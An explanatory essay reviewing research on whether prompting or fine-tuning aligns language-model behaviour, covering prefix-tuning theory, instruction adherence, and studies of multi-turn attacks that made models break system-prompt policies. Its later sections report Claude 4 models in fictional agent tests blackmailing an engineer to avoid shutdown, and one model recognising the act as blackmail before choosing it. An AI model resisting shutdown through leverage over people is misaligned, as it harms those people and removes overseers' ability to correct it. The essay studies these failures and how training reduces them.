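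Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. With 3 to 30 examples, prompting produced better first replies from Llama-3.1-8B, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match them. But fine-tuning was consistently better on the second reply, even though the examples had only one turn. Adding more of these examples to the prompt made the second reply worse. Fine-tuning carried over to a situation the examples hadn't shown, while the prompted model seems to have copied their format.

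Mistral-7B v0.2 showed much of the behaviour without any examples. Its first replies on MT-Bench scored 6.52, provided that the program always picked the most probable token and discouraged repetition, compared with 6.99 with URIAL. The prompt improved a behaviour the base model could already produce, as the selection claim predicts. However, MT-Bench doesn't test safety, and Lin and colleagues' safety ratings come from a different set of requests.

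### What a prompt can change in attention

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives a mathematical reason for the limit. The paper studies prefixes, which are lists of numbers placed ahead of the input at every layer of a model. Training changes the prefix but not the model's weights. A prefix can reproduce the effect of any ordinary prompt in the same position, so the limits of prefixes also apply to prompts.

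An attention head working at position *i* gives each position *j* in the text a weight Aᵢⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. If a prefix one token long takes a share *a* of the attention, the other weights become

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − a) · Aᵢⱼ

If an attention head gives 60% of its attention to a question's subject and 20% to the answer in a document, a prefix that takes half of the attention reduces those shares to 30% and 10%. The subject still gets three times as much as the answer, and no prefix can change that ratio within the layer. Fine-tuning can change it because it alters the weights that determine the attention.

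The prefix also changes the head's output, from *t* to

t′ = a · v + (1 − a) · t

where *v* is a list of numbers that depends on the prefix and not on the text that follows. The prefix therefore pushes every output in the same direction, though how far it pushes depends on the text. A longer prefix adds more possible directions.

This result assumes that the prompt hasn't already altered the text's representation, which is strictly true only in the first layer. The push changes the input to later layers, so a prompt can affect what they attend to, although Petrov and colleagues show that prompting still has a more restricted influence than fine-tuning. The result also assumes that the prompt comes before the text, but RAG prompts often put the question or instruction after the documents. Petrov and colleagues leave that case open.

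Experiments tested the idea on small models whose training was completely controlled. One model had been trained only to sort ten digits in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a prefix instead it scored 0%. Another model had been trained on four tasks: sorting in each direction, adding one to each number, and adding two. Without a prefix, it had no information about which task to do and got about a quarter right. With a prefix for one of the tasks, it scored 90–98% on that task.

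A prefix could also combine skills. With a prefix, a larger model that had learned the same four tasks scored 93% at sorting digits and then adding one, a combination it hadn't been trained on. But prefixes failed almost completely when the task was to replace each number with a count of how often it appeared. A smaller model reached 92% on this task when its weights were changed using as many adjustable values as the prefix had, so the prefix's size wasn't the problem.

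These are the cleanest tests of the selection claim, because the researchers knew in advance what each model had learned. They also show that "available" has to include new combinations of learned skills. Researchers have a much harder time knowing what is available in a large model trained on trillions of words, and Petrov and colleagues say their toy-model results don't settle how far the limits apply to such models.

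*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed language models' attention patterns considerably but still performed badly. This challenges the explanation because it suggests that an inability to change attention isn't the main reason prefixes do poorly in practice. The result is consistent with the equations, which allow a prefix to take attention from the text and to influence later layers.

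Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar limit through probability. They treat a trained model as a predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which task it faces. In its simplest form, the idea is Bayes' rule:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | task) · p(task)

The last term is how probable the task was given the model's training, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If that probability is zero, no prompt can raise it. If it is merely low, a short instruction may fail where a longer or clearer one would work, so on this account availability is a matter of degree. Genewein and colleagues conclude that some of prompting's limits can be overcome only by changing the weights.

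### Instructions in long conversations

Developers usually put lasting instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's first message. These instructions have to keep working as the conversation grows, so it isn't enough for them to select a behaviour once.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated long conversations using constraints taken from real ones. Models followed the constraints less well as the conversations went on, and accuracy fell by more than 40% when several constraints applied at once. The constraints came from the user, who could change or contradict them later, so a fixed system prompt may be easier to follow.

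Adherence may not keep declining. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), adherence under pressure levelled off after the second turn. The paper also distinguishes remembering a constraint from obeying it, since a model may be able to repeat a rule that its answer breaks. Reminding such a model of the rule may not help.

A user who works against an instruction can make a model break it more often than a long conversation does. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested six models on custom policies like those a company might put in a system prompt. The models broke the policies less than 4% of the time in single exchanges and less than 8% in ordinary conversations. When an automated attacker steered the conversation, the rate rose to 25% for GPT-4o and 84% for Qwen3-8B. These higher rates count a policy as broken if any of five attack strategies worked. Current models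 may resist such attacks better.

The two OpenAI models had the lowest rates under attack. OpenAI had trained them to prioritize some sources of instructions over others, which fits the reply that obedience to a prompt comes from training. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-4o mini did only slightly better than Llama 3.3 70B.

### Training can also fail to carry over

If prompting only selects behaviours, training seems the natural way to install them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that how well training works depends heavily on the examples used. They were trying to correct a serious failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown when working as agents in fictional tests.

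Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of chats without tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so a detail in the prompt could weaken the effect of training.

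The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down a chance to misbehave, in situations similar to the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with an extra system prompt. The best version called for openness, respect for rules and leaving final decisions to humans, and it produced replies that discussed the ethics of the situation more. They removed this prompt before training on the replies, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

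In this experiment, the prompt drew out better replies that the model could already write, and training made similar replies the default without the prompt, so a developer can use both methods.

Even the improved scores didn't show that the model would behave well elsewhere. Training on scenarios close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training on a different dataset, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, improved the audit results. It also reduced misbehaviour on the tests to about 1%, matching the best result from the similar scenarios with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero after Anthropic trained it on the similar scenarios. But in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

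Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team still considered this a general problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's assessment rather than an experimental result, but the team investigates misbehaviour in Anthropic's own models.

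OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similar difficulty with midtraining, a stage between a model's general training on text and its training as an assistant. OpenAI used documents that portray AI as aligned or misaligned. Those portraying misaligned AI worsened behaviour in tests close to their content, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agent work, the two kinds of document led to similar scores.

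Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Anthropic's principles and with stories about AIs behaving well. These cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefits lasted through further training. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so we can't tell from the results why one effect lasted and the other faded.

Earlier training also affects what a model learns from alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values.

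Some training does generalize to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers could already measure these failures, so it was possible to tell whether a method worked.

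### Is faithfulness a good stand-in for alignment?

A model can sometimes serve its user better by departing from the retrieved document, for instance by correcting a misprinted date, even though a strict faithfulness test would count the correction as an error. If the model departs from the document because its developers trained it to be accurate, the result reflects a conflict between accuracy and faithfulness, and is little evidence about whether prompts can align behaviour.

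This objection weakens the evidence from knowledge conflicts, particularly where the document is obviously false. It is weaker when a model invents an answer or cites a document that doesn't support its claim, because that misleads the user whatever the instruction was.

Faithfulness failures also tend to have different causes from the failures that most worry alignment researchers. A model that answers from an inadequate passage may not have noticed that the passage was inadequate. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, however, models that chose blackmail often identified the ethical problem first. One model wrote that its plan could count as blackmail, then prioritised its assigned goal. Better reading would not have prevented that, so RAG tests are weak evidence about whether a prompt can stop a model from doing something it recognises as wrong.

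### Which inferences survive

Developers shouldn't expect a prompt to supply an ability that a model lacks, and small models may lack the ability to recognise missing evidence. Prompting can still align some behaviour, since URIAL's prompts improved base models' safety ratings and 2026 models follow plain instructions well. The RAG evidence doesn't justify assuming that prompting has the same limit for honesty in general, where the obstacle may not be a missing ability.

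The behaviours that a prompt doesn't select remain in the model, which also matters for safety. Petrov and colleagues suggest that a model probably can't learn new harmful behaviour from an adversarial prompt. They argue that when such a prompt works, the behaviour was already in the model and alignment training had only masked it. Their evidence comes from toy models, but the same reasoning applies to a developer's system prompt. If that prompt can select the wanted behaviour, a later user message may be able to select a different one.
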